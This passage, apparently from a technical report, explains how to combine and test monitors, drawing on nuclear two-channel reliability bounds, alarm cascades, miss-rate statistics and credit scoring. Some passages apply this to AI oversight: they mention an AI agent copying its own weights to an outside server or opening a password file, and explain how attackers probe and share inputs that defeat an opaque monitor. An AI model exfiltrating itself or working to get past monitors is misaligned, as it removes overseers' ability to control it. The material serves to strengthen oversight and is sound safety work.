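The match with opaque and transparent monitors is loose, since engineers can at least read the primary system's code. But the pairing of a complex system with a simple one is the same, and it led to a result that avoids the covariance altogether. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Channel A fails on a fraction pA of demands. Channel B is simple enough that it may be "perfect", meaning that it contains no fault that could ever stop it from acting on a demand, and pB is the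 probability that it does contain such a fault. If either channel can bring the system to safety, then

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ pA × pB

The proof has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so a joint failure requires A to fail on this demand and B to be imperfect.
3. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail alongside A. The proof assumes the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
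4. Whether B contains a fault was settled before the demand arrived. For someone who already knows pA, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on the next random demand. The two events are therefore independent, and their joint probability is pA × pB.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain the last step with two urns. One holds a ball for every possible demand, and the balls for demands on which A fails are black. The other holds a ball for every version of B that its developers might have produced, and the balls for faulty versions are black. The draw from one urn does not affect the draw from the other. If both channels were described by ordinary failure rates, there would be only one urn, because the same demand tests both channels.

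With pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, the system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. Knowing only that channel B fails on 1 demand in 100 would not justify that figure, because B might fail on every demand that A fails on. The system would then fail on 1 demand in 1,000.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an average over plants that might have been built. In 99 out of 100, channel B is perfect and the two channels never fail together. In the remaining one, they may fail together on 1 demand in 1,000, and the operator can't tell which kind of plant it has. The result also applies only to demands that channel B is designed to handle. On the rarest faults, which Sizewell B's secondary system was not meant to cover, the reactor depends on the primary system alone.

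### Uncertainty about the two numbers

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly. Testers can estimate pA down to about 1 in 10,000 by running random demands that match real operation. Assessors have to judge pB from evidence such as a mathematical proof that the design meets its specification. Littlewood and Rushby think values of pB between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible, though they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such a number. A single failure of B in the final tests would invalidate these estimates, because it would show that B is imperfect.

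Doubts about the two channels can be connected even though the events are independent. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the system had to do, and so lose confidence in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C that some common fault defeats both channels, and treat the remaining doubts as separate:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

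Here pA and pB are the assessor's average estimates assuming no common fault. With C at 1 in 100,000, the lowest value that UK nuclear guidance recommended claiming for common faults, the example gives about 2 in 100,000. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the calculation with pB at 1 in 1,000 and gets about 1.1 in 100,000. Making B ten times more trustworthy removes less than half of the risk, because C accounts for most of what remains. *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) similarly reports that the common failure rates assigned to the two systems limited the claims for their reliability, while random failures did not.

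The bound is also sensitive to the worst values of pA and pB that the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues take an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that pB is below 1 in 100. The average chance of system failure could still be about 1 in 20, because the assessor has not ruled out that both 5% doubts come true together, with A failing on every demand and B certain to be faulty. If the assessor adds that pA is certainly no worse than 1 in 1,000 and pB no worse than 1 in 10, the bound falls to about 5 in a million. Almost all of this improvement comes from the two worst-case limits, which somebody would have to justify, and none of it comes from new testing.

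Assessors can avoid this problem by asking for a confidence level instead of an average. The rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is below the same figure can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. A safety case still has to deal with the remaining 15% of doubt.

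Channel B may not need to be perfect. Zhao and colleagues call a channel "quasi-perfect" if its failure rate is below some tiny number ε, and prove that the system then fails with probability at most ε(1 − pB) + pA·pB, where pB is now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect. If ε were 1 in 10,000, channel B would have a 99% chance of never failing in a reactor with two demands a year for 50 years. With that ε and the same pA and pB as before, the bound is about 1.1 in 10,000, which is eleven times the bound for true perfection but about a ninth of A's own failure probability.

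Some safety cases simply multiply the failure rates of two imperfect channels. Zhao and colleagues have seen people argue that this is safe because each rate is a deliberate overestimate. In the example of easy and hard cases, the analyst would have to state both miss rates as 18% instead of 10% for their product to reach the true joint miss rate of 3.25%. Without knowing the covariance, the analyst can't tell how large the overestimates need to be.

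### False activations and aircraft monitors

If either channel can shut down a reactor, either can also do it for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby add up the expected costs per unit of time:

risk ≤ c₁·d·(C + pA·pB) + c₂·FA + c₃·FB·qB

In the first term, d is how often demands occur and c₁ is the cost of failing to act on one. FA is the rate of false activations by A, and c₂ is the cost of each. The last term is the risk that B adds: qB is the probability that B has a fault causing false activations, FB is how often they happen if it does, and c₃ is the cost of each.

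Rare demands shrink the first term but not the others. Suppose there are two demands a year and B causes one unnecessary shutdown every ten years. The reactor would fail to shut down 0.002 times a year without B and 0.00004 times a year with it (using the 2 in 100,000 above). B thus prevents about one failure for every 51 unnecessary shutdowns. Using B is an easy choice for a reactor, but a company whose monitor sometimes freezes customers' accounts might decide differently.

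Aircraft need another arrangement, because most of their systems can't simply stop. In the design that Littlewood and Rushby analyse, channel A does the work, such as pumping fuel between tanks, while channel B only monitors and raises an alarm so that pilots or another system can take over. Undetected failures occur at a rate of at most M + FA·pB, where FA now means the rate at which A fails and M is the rate of failures in parts that both channels share, such as sensors. Even a pB of 1 in 1,000 greatly reduces the risk. Aviation guidelines already accept that an operational channel built to the lower "Level C" standard can achieve Level A, the highest, if it has a Level A monitor.

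All the false alarms come from the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if a false alarm is dangerous, the chance that the monitor has a fault causing one may need to be as low as 1 in a million, unless tests show that such a fault would rarely matter. A much higher chance is acceptable when the alarm only prompts pilots to check something.

The design around a monitor can defeat it, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but the computer in charge could not get its commands to the pumps. A simpler unit had its own low-fuel alarm, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this was probably meant to avoid false alarms. The crew landed at Amsterdam, and investigators recommended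 that the simple alarm should always be able to sound. An organisation would repeat this mistake if it acted on its old monitor's alarms only after the new monitor had officially failed.

The second incident was a false alarm. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. The plane had rolled faster than 40 degrees a second, and a monitor that treated any roll that fast as a sign of faulty data had reset part of the electronics. The monitor had followed its rule, but the rule was a poor guide to whether the electronics had failed.

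### Which monitors could be perfect

The A300 case limits how far the theorem applies to other monitors. A program can apply a rule perfectly, but how well the rule matches the harm varies from case to case. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that this match must be measured as a rate, like the reliability of channel A.

The rule "hold any payment above £10,000 to a new account" takes a few lines of code, which an engineer could plausibly prove correct. The rule is therefore possibly perfect at stopping such payments, but it is certainly imperfect at detecting fraud, because it misses split payments. For fraud detection, pB equals 1 and the bound is pA, so the theorem guarantees no improvement over the opaque monitor alone. The same is true of a keyword filter for dangerous conversations or a hospital score for deteriorating patients, where a nurse may add up the points correctly and still miss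 a patient whose measurements look normal. Only the covariance result applies to monitors of this kind.

A narrow rule protects only the cases within its scope. If it covers a share s of bad cases and the opaque monitor misses a fraction pA of every type, the combined miss rate is at most

s·pA·pB + (1 − s)·pA

With s at 10%, pA at 10% and pB at 1%, the combined miss rate is 0.01% + 9% = 9.01%. The rule nearly eliminates misses in the tenth of cases it covers and has no effect on the rest. Adding it may still be worthwhile if that tenth contains the worst harms, such as an AI agent copying its own weights to an outside server.

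The narrow rule is more valuable when there are attackers. The product pA × pB assumes random demands, and someone who searches for inputs that defeat the opaque monitor can push pA towards 1. The second and third steps of the proof hold however the inputs arise, so within the rule's scope the chance of failure is still at most pB. Two imperfect monitors have no such upper limit. In the opening example, an attacker who used only hard cases would get past both 30% of the time, and one who found even harder cases would get past both more often.

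In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), a narrow check succeeded where language models failed. Nine models had to spot values that did not belong in their field. When the mismatch was as plain as possible, they averaged 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. A 20-line program that looked up each value in the list for its field got the best attainable score. The models did almost perfectly once they were told what to compare, so the program did better because its author already knew what to look for.

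Neural networks are poor candidates for channel B. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that a network is unlikely to qualify as possibly perfect, because there are so many ways to construct inputs that fool it, and proposes running a second monitor beside it. But without a written safety specification, that monitor has to predict from samples which inputs are safe, so it can also make mistakes.

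*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) recommends two channels for driverless freight trains, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. Either channel can report an obstacle. The paper leaves AI out of one channel to make the two channels' failures independent. Using different methods probably reduces the covariance between these failures, but fog could hide an obstacle from both channels, so their independence needs testing.

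Nuclear regulators apply similar reasoning without relying on the theorem. In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors that 1 failure in 10,000 demands is the best anyone can currently justify claiming for a single computer-based safety system. When the most important functions need diverse systems and one of them is computer-based, ONR expects another to work without a computer. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position from bodies in nine countries, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software considers its recommendations applicable to machine learning as well.

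### Parallel alarm, agreement and cascade

Most organisations will be combining two imperfect monitors, and the error rates depend on how they combine them. Let m₁ and m₂ be the monitors' miss rates, f₁ and f₂ their false-alarm rates, b the share of bad cases that both miss, and a the share of harmless cases that both flag. If either monitor can raise the alarm alone, the miss rate is b and the false-alarm rate is f₁ + f₂ − a. If both must agree, the miss rate is m₁ + m₂ − b and the false-alarm rate is a.

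A cascade has the same error rates as required agreement if the thresholds are the same, because both raise an alarm only when both monitors flag a case. The advantage of a cascade is that it takes less computation, since the second monitor runs only on the cases the first one flags.

The table uses the two monitors from the start of this section. Each misses 10% of bad cases, and both miss the same 3.25%. The table also assumes that each flags 2% of harmless cases and that both flag the same 0.5%.

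| Arrangement | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Positive predictive value if 1% of cases are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either monitor alone | 10% | 2% | 31% |
| Parallel alarm | 3.25% | 3.5% | 22% |
| Required agreement or cascade | 16.75% | 0.5% | 63% |

An organisation can reduce both kinds of error by using more monitors. Each of Sizewell B's two systems has four redundant channels and acts when any two of them trigger. If their errors were independent, four monitors with the error rates in the table would miss 0.37% of bad cases under that rule and flag 0.23% of harmless ones. Redundant copies protect well against a broken sensor, because it usually affects only one copy, but they give no protection against a software fault that all four contain.

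When an old monitor comes first in a cascade, the new one can catch only the bad cases that the old one flags. If the old monitor misses 20 of every 100 bad cases, the cascade can catch at most 80. If the new monitor would catch 90 alone, the cascade catches between 70 and 80, depending on how far the two monitors' misses overlap. An organisation that introduced the new monitor this way, perhaps because it seemed cautious, would get fewer false alarms than with the old monitor alone. But it would also miss more bad cases, unless the old monitor also misses every case the new one misses.

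Lowering the old monitor's threshold raises the cap on the share of bad cases the cascade can catch. Suppose that at a very low threshold the old monitor misses only 2% of bad cases but flags 20% of harmless ones. The cascade then misses between 10% and 12% of bad cases, and the new monitor has to examine only about 2,080 of every 10,000 cases. About 95% of the old monitor's flags are false at this threshold, so it can save computation but can no longer serve as an alarm by itself.

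In a parallel alarm, the old monitor can only add catches and false alarms. For the pair in the table, adding the old monitor to the new one catches 6.75 more bad cases in every 10,000 and raises about 149 more false alarms, or 22 for each extra catch. At the earlier prices of £10,000 for a miss and £50 for a false alarm, the extra catches save £67,500 and the extra false alarms cost about £7,400.

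The organisation could also use those 149 false alarms differently, by lowering the new monitor's threshold until it alone flags 3.5% of harmless cases. A fair comparison is between the parallel alarm and the new monitor at that threshold. If the new monitor alone catches as many bad cases, the old one adds nothing in normal operation, and whether to keep it depends on how much it helps when the new monitor breaks down or meets something its tests did not cover.

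## Statistical calculations of how much testing each step needs

All the calculations so far treat the monitors' error rates as known, but in practice an organisation has to estimate them. The miss rate is harder to estimate because bad cases are usually scarce and someone has to find them first. The false-alarm rate is easier because harmless cases are plentiful. For example, 200 false alarms in 10,000 harmless cases put the rate at 2%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points.

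### When a test finds no misses

A monitor that catches all n bad cases in a test may still miss some later. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, it passes such a test with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still pass 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n once n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three", which they took from the statistician Hanley. If a monitor catches 300 bad cases out of 300, the organisation can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1%.

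Surgeons needed the reminder because some claimed that their keyhole operations caused no deaths or complications. Eypasch and colleagues collected published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

In live traffic where 1 case in 10,000 is bad, an organisation would need about 3 million cases to find 300 bad ones. Any miss during the test raises the number of bad cases needed. With n bad cases, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.7/n after one miss and 6.3/n after two, so supporting a claim that the miss rate is at most 1% takes about 470 or 630 bad cases.

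These bounds depend on the amount of testing as well as the monitor's risk, so they are a poor way to choose between two monitors. An old monitor with no misses in 3,000 bad cases gets a bound of 0.1%, and a new one with no misses in 300 gets 1%, though nothing suggests that the new one is worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing options this way can produce incoherent assessments.

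### Testing both monitors on the same cases

It is better to run both monitors on the same bad cases. Suppose they give these results on 500 of them:

| | New monitor catches | New monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor catches | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Old monitor misses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 500 |

The old monitor catches 80% and the new one 88%. Only the 80 cases on which they disagree help to decide which is better, and the new monitor is right on 60 of those. The standard error of the difference is

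√(60 + 20 − (60 − 20)²/500) / 500 = 1.75 points

so the new monitor is ahead by 8 points, with a 95% interval of about 4.6 to 11.4.

Testing each monitor on its own set of 500 bad cases would take twice as many cases and still give a wider interval, about 3.5 to 12.5 points, because one set might happen to be harder than the other. To match the precision of the paired test, the organisation would need about 865 bad cases for each monitor, or 1,730 altogether.

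An 8-point lead is a good reason to give the new monitor more authority, but not to retire the old one. The new monitor alone misses 60 of the 500 cases, while an alarm that sounds when either monitor flags a case would miss only 40, because the old monitor caught 20 that the new one missed. The organisation should read those 20 cases. If most of them involve the same behaviour, such as an AI agent opening a password file, a narrow rule or some retraining might cover them, and the organisation could then test the fix on fresh cases.

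### How much worse is acceptable

An organisation may want a new monitor because it is cheaper or raises fewer false alarms, and only need to know that it isn't much worse at catching problems than the old one. Medical researchers call a test of this kind a non-inferiority trial. They choose a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept, and the European Medicines Agency expects the 95% confidence interval for the difference to exclude a loss that large or larger. With a margin of 2 points, an interval from 1 point worse to 3 points better passes, but one from 3 points worse to 5 points better fails, even though the best estimate is 1 point better in both cases.

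The agency's guideline gives no general rule for choosing the margin and requires both clinical and statistical reasons for each choice. For a monitor, the people accountable for a miss should set the margin, after consulting those whom a miss would harm. The clinical safety lead might set it in a hospital, and the risk committee in a bank. The team that built the new monitor shouldn't set it, because they benefit from a wide margin. The margin also has to be chosen before anyone sees the results, since afterwards it is easy to pick one that the monitor already meets.

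Retiring the old monitor always raises this kind of question, because removing it from a parallel alarm can only reduce the number of bad cases caught. In the table, the loss is 4% of bad cases (95% interval about 2.3% to 5.7%), so retirement fails any margin below 5.7 percentage points.

A margin based on costs would be much smaller. For the pair of monitors in the previous section, retiring the old one would save about £7,400 in false alarms per 10,000 cases. At £10,000 a miss, that saving would cover about 0.7 extra misses per 100 bad cases, so the margin should be about 0.7 percentage points, or a little more if the old monitor is expensive to run. By the rule of three, about 400 bad cases would be enough to show that the loss is within this margin, provided that the new monitor caught every case the old one caught.

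Comparing the new monitor with the old one alone takes more cases, because each catches some that the other misses. Suppose the two are equally good and disagree on 16% of bad cases, as in the table. To have an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about 500 bad cases for a margin of 5 points, 3,100 for 2 points and 12,600 for 1 point. Showing that the new monitor is better by any amount can take far fewer bad cases, about 190 for an 80% chance if its true advantage is 8 points.

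Margins can also add up. If each update may be up to 2 points worse than the previous version, five updates could lose 10 points without any failing its test. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this decline "bio-creep". In its simulations, the decline occurred regularly under approval policies with no guaranteed limit on errors. Policies with such a limit controlled it and still approved most of the useful updates. An organisation can also compare each update with the original monitor, which is easiest if the original is still running.

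### Misses that nobody reviews

The table includes 40 cases that both monitors missed, so someone must have identified them without using either. In live use that rarely happens, because reviewers look mainly at alarms. The resulting error is called verification bias. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the example of the exercise stress test for heart disease. Some patients who test positive then have an X-ray examination of their arteries, but very few who test negative do, so doctors seldom learn which negative results were wrong. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* points out that the definitive test can be too invasive or expensive to give to everyone.

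If reviewers examined every alarm from either monitor, they would find 460 of the 500 bad cases. The old monitor would appear to miss 13% of bad cases when it actually misses 20%, and the new one 4% when it actually misses 12%. Reviewers would still rank the monitors correctly, because the new one catches 440 cases and the old one 400, however many both miss.

Reviewing only the old monitor's alarms, which is all that most past records contain, can reverse the ranking of the two monitors. The reviewers would know of only the 400 bad cases that the old monitor caught. The new monitor caught 380 of those, so it would look 5 points worse even though it is better. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* describes how uneven checking in medical screening trials can likewise lead researchers to choose the wrong test. Lenders have a related problem with the applicants they refused.

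A silent run therefore has to include a random review of cases that neither monitor flagged. Suppose the 500 bad cases come from 50,000 live ones, and the monitors together flag 3.5% of harmless cases. About 47,800 cases then go unflagged, and 40 of them are bad. A random review of 5,000 unflagged cases would find about four bad ones, which scales up to an estimate of 38 missed in total. The 95% interval is wide, from about 10 to 98, or 2% to 18% of all bad cases, but this is still far better than assuming that the monitors together miss none.

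Random review works much less well when bad cases are rarer. If the same 500 bad cases are spread among 5 million live cases, a review of 5,000 unflagged cases will almost certainly find no bad ones. By the rule of three, up to 0.06% of the 4.8 million unflagged cases could still be bad. If about 2,900 were bad, the monitors would be missing 86% of all bad cases.

Reviewers can improve on this by sampling more cases from just below the alarm threshold and giving each one less weight in the estimate. If the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged cases contained 30 of the 40 misses, reviewing 5,000 cases from that group would find about three misses. Reviewers still have to check some low-scoring cases, because an opaque monitor's worst misses are the ones it scores as harmless.

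### Relying on the old monitor's record

An organisation might hope to test a new monitor less by arguing that the old one has a good record and the new one is probably better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much a cautious assessor can conclude from this argument. Like the reactor calculations above, theirs concern the probability of failure on a random demand, which for a monitor is the miss rate. Their results apply only if the new system does the same job in the same conditions as the old one.

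In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on less than 1 demand in 1,000, based on its record, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one. Many probability distributions fit these beliefs, and the method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses whichever gives the worst result.

Both beliefs are true with a probability of at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. The new system then fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. In the remaining 11%, nothing rules out a system that fails every time. The expected failure probability before any testing is therefore at most

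0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.111

Tests without a failure reduce this bound:

| Tests passed | Bound on the expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 |

The first ten tests achieve most of the reduction because they rule out a system that nearly always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a system that fails on about 1 demand in 10, which would have a 37% chance of passing all ten by luck. Later tests lower the bound only slightly, and no number of them brings it below 0.001, because the assessor has claimed only that the old system's failure probability is below 0.001 and that the new system is no worse. Both might be only just below 0.001. Stronger knowledge of the old system removes this limit. If the assessor is also 50% confident that the old system has no faults, the bound after 10,000 tests is 0.000037.

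The floor makes the method unhelpful for many ordinary monitors. When a scorecard misses 20% of bad cases, its record cannot support a bound below 20% on its replacement's miss rate, which the paired test above already puts at about 12%. The method is more useful for a narrow rule that may be perfect within its scope.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that an assessor who is certain the new system is no worse than the old one will be too optimistic if they start from their beliefs about the old system and update them with the new system's test results. The old system may have been bad and the new one only somewhat better, good enough to pass the tests but still likely to fail in service. In one of their examples, this method gives an expected failure probability of about 0.00008 after 10,000 failure-free tests, while the conservative answer is 0.00014.

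The weakest input is the 90% confidence in the improvement. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and its authors knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on their confidence in an improvement. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) discusses where such confidence might come from. If engineers keep the old system and add an independent safety monitor that can also act, the result is very likely to be no worse, however good the old system was. If they instead replace the system with one built by better methods, they know only that such methods usually give better results, and this particular product may be an exception. The case for expecting an improvement is therefore much stronger when adding a parallel alarm than when replacing the old monitor.

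A longer failure-free record for the old system can increase the testing that the new one needs. Salako and colleagues consider an assessor who wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million runs, and who starts out 90% confident that it meets a much stricter design goal. With no predecessor, the system needs 75.5 million runs without failure. If it replaces an older system, the requirement falls over part of the range as the older system's failure-free record grows, but eventually rises without limit. A very long record suggests that the old system was nearly perfect, which makes "no worse than the old one" a harder standard, and the assessor has not ruled out that the new system falls well short of it.

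Even when a system has no predecessor, cautious assumptions can greatly increase the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many tests would justify a 99% chance that software handles its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor initially treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 tests without failure are enough. If the assessor assumes only the probabilities that this gives to three broad ranges, and nothing about how probability is spread within them, 46,861 are needed. If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. The first approach requires fewer tests because it relies on a detailed assumption for which there may be no evidence.

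Salako and Muhammad also cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright. After a failure and repair, it is more cautious to keep the failure on record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero, although restarting sounds strict. A developer who retrains a monitor after every miss and reports only the clean run since then makes the mistake of restarting the count.

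*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because cautious bounds can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose an old monitor misses 12% of bad cases and a new one has caught all 20 it has seen. The upper bound on the new monitor's miss rate is 14%, so an organisation that compared this bound with 12% would keep the old monitor. Yet a monitor that missed 12% of bad cases would catch all 20 only about 8% of the time. For steps that are easy to undo, such as showing the new monitor's score to a human reviewer, the organisation should probably use its best estimate of the miss rate. The conservative bound makes more sense for deciding whether to retire the old monitor.

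### What testing before use cannot show

Neither approach can show that a complex system almost never fails. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing and an observer with no earlier opinion about it. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

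which is one half when t equals t₀. Aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, has to believe in the million almost from the start.

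AI developers would reach the same limit with a filter meant to let through at most 1 dangerous request in 100,000. By the rule of three, the filter would have to catch about 300,000 dangerous test requests without a miss to show that it meets this target.

A supplier's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If all of its last n products met their target, and the next is a similar product, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one also succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of failure. They also discuss buying a new model of alarm system. The new model's effect on safety depends on missed alarms, false alarms, how it presents information and how its operators are trained, so the risk is fairly easy to assess only if the new model is almost identical to the old one. An opaque monitor that works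 quite differently from the scorecard it replaces is far from meeting this condition.

Some readers took the 1993 paper to mean that nobody could ever demonstrate a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) replied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had set no such figure, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt was whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the results could recognise a failure.

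Doubt about whether tests are independent can eventually outweigh their results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor with a 5% suspicion that tests are not independent, with successes tending to cluster. As tests without failure accumulate, the assessor's conservative confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that failures went unnoticed, more than that the system is good.

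Tests of AI monitors are prone to correlated results because developers can generate many versions of the same attack. Suppose 300 bad cases consist of 30 attacks with ten versions each, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. They then provide roughly as much evidence as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, independent cases. If the monitor catches all 300, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 5.5%, instead of the 1% it would be if all 300 cases were independent.

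### Changing inputs and opponents who adapt

Every figure above applies to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of bad cases of familiar types and 75% of unfamiliar ones. If 10% of bad cases are unfamiliar, it misses 12% overall. If 40% are unfamiliar, it misses 33%, even though the monitor is the same. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

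Old results also become less useful as inputs change, which limits how many an organisation can use. If its traffic changes substantially every three months and contains 100 bad cases in that time, even a monitor that catches all 100 cannot be shown to have a miss rate below 3%.

The figures are even less reliable against opponents, who don't choose their inputs at random. With a monitor that misses 1% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. They can then repeat the one that worked and share it with others, and the monitor may miss nearly every copy.

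Attackers may also have had years to learn the old monitor's weaknesses and no time to study the new one, so part of the new monitor's 8-point lead could disappear once it is in use. The old monitor could become more useful, because attackers who target the new one may stop hiding the signs that the old one detects. The number of cases that only the old monitor catches would then rise above 20 in 500, but the organisation would see this only if the old monitor were still running.

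## Comparisons on past loans: scorecards and machine-learned credit models

Lenders keep records of past loans and how they ended, so they can test a new credit model on thousands of defaults. In this setting, a bad case is a borrower who defaults, and an alarm is a refusal to lend. The machine-learned model usually does better than the scorecard in these tests, by amounts that range from trivial to large. But the tests leave out many of the cases that matter most, because the old scorecard helped decide who got a loan, and the lender can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

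### How a scorecard gets its points

The developer of a scorecard sorts each characteristic into bins and counts how many borrowers in each bin repaid. The bin's weight of evidence, in the form that Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, give, is

ln(share of all good borrowers in the bin / share of all defaulters in the bin)

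Suppose that 9,000 past borrowers repaid and 1,000 defaulted:

| Available credit in use | Repaid | Defaulted | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 5,400 | 300 | 0.69 | 16 |
| 30–70% | 2,700 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 70% | 900 | 400 | −1.39 | −32 |

The lowest bin holds 60% of the good borrowers and 30% of the defaulters, so its weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of 60/30, or 0.69. To get the characteristic's "information value", developers subtract each bin's share of defaulters from its share of good borrowers, multiply the difference by the bin's weight of evidence, and add up the results. Here the total is 0.62. Kanziga and colleagues drop any characteristic with an information value below 0.02.

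Next, a logistic regression fits one coefficient per characteristic, all at once. Heavy borrowing and late payments both reflect financial stress, and fitting them together keeps the scorecard from counting that stress twice. The points in the table are based on a coefficient of 0.8 and a scale on which 20 extra points double the odds of repayment.

Statisticians have scored borrowers since 1941, and by the 1990s logistic regression was the industry's standard method. According to Kanziga and colleagues, lenders liked that it gave them a probability and coefficients they could interpret, and regulators accepted it.

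The drawback is that a scorecard gives a bin the same points whatever else is in the file. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of an applicant using 85% of their available credit. The weight of evidence is the same whether the applicant has a spotless fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent missed payments.

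### How large the accuracy gap is

Gradient boosting can treat those two applicants differently. It starts from the same prediction for everyone, fits a small decision tree to the errors, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction, and repeats. Each tree can test several characteristics in turn, so the effect of one can depend on another. One model that Kanziga and colleagues used, built with the popular program XGBoost, had 400 trees, each up to four tests deep. Such a model can contain 6,400 separate values, too many for anyone to work through.

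For a decade, researchers took their estimate of the gap from a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues, who compared 41 methods on several credit datasets. As Kanziga and colleagues summarise it, methods that combine many models consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUROC. Recent results are more spread out:

| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.056 |
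| FICO home-equity credit lines | 0.789 | 0.801 | 0.012 |
| Lending Club personal loans | 0.665 | 0.669 | 0.003 |

The Taiwanese figures come from Kanziga and colleagues and cover 30,000 cardholders, about 22% of whom defaulted the following month. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) reports the home-equity figures, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. The Lending Club figures are from *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025).

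Only the Lending Club test resembles what a lender would face. Schwartz and colleagues trained their models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from August 2015 to December 2018. The other two tests split the borrowers at random, so a model could benefit from patterns that would be gone a year later. That might explain why the gap is smallest in the hardest test, but this is only a guess because the datasets differ in many other ways. Schwartz and colleagues also say they did not tune their starting models extensively, which may have worsened XGBoost's results.

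They tested a third kind of model, the explainable boosting machine. It uses boosting but fits each small tree to a single characteristic, so the finished model has one curve per characteristic, and the score is the sum of the curves' values. It reached 0.674, ahead of XGBoost, and 0.672 with 20 inputs instead of 87. On these loans, at least, the results support Rudin's claim that readable models can match opaque ones on tabular data.

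Reading the curves was also somewhat useful. When the team let the model combine pairs of characteristics, one pair term appeared to give people with high incomes and small loans a higher default risk than people with low incomes and large loans. The total prediction may still have been sensible, because a pair term only corrects the two separate curves. Adding nine such pairs improved the F1 score by at most 0.4%, so a lender could leave them all out.

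### What a gain in AUROC is worth

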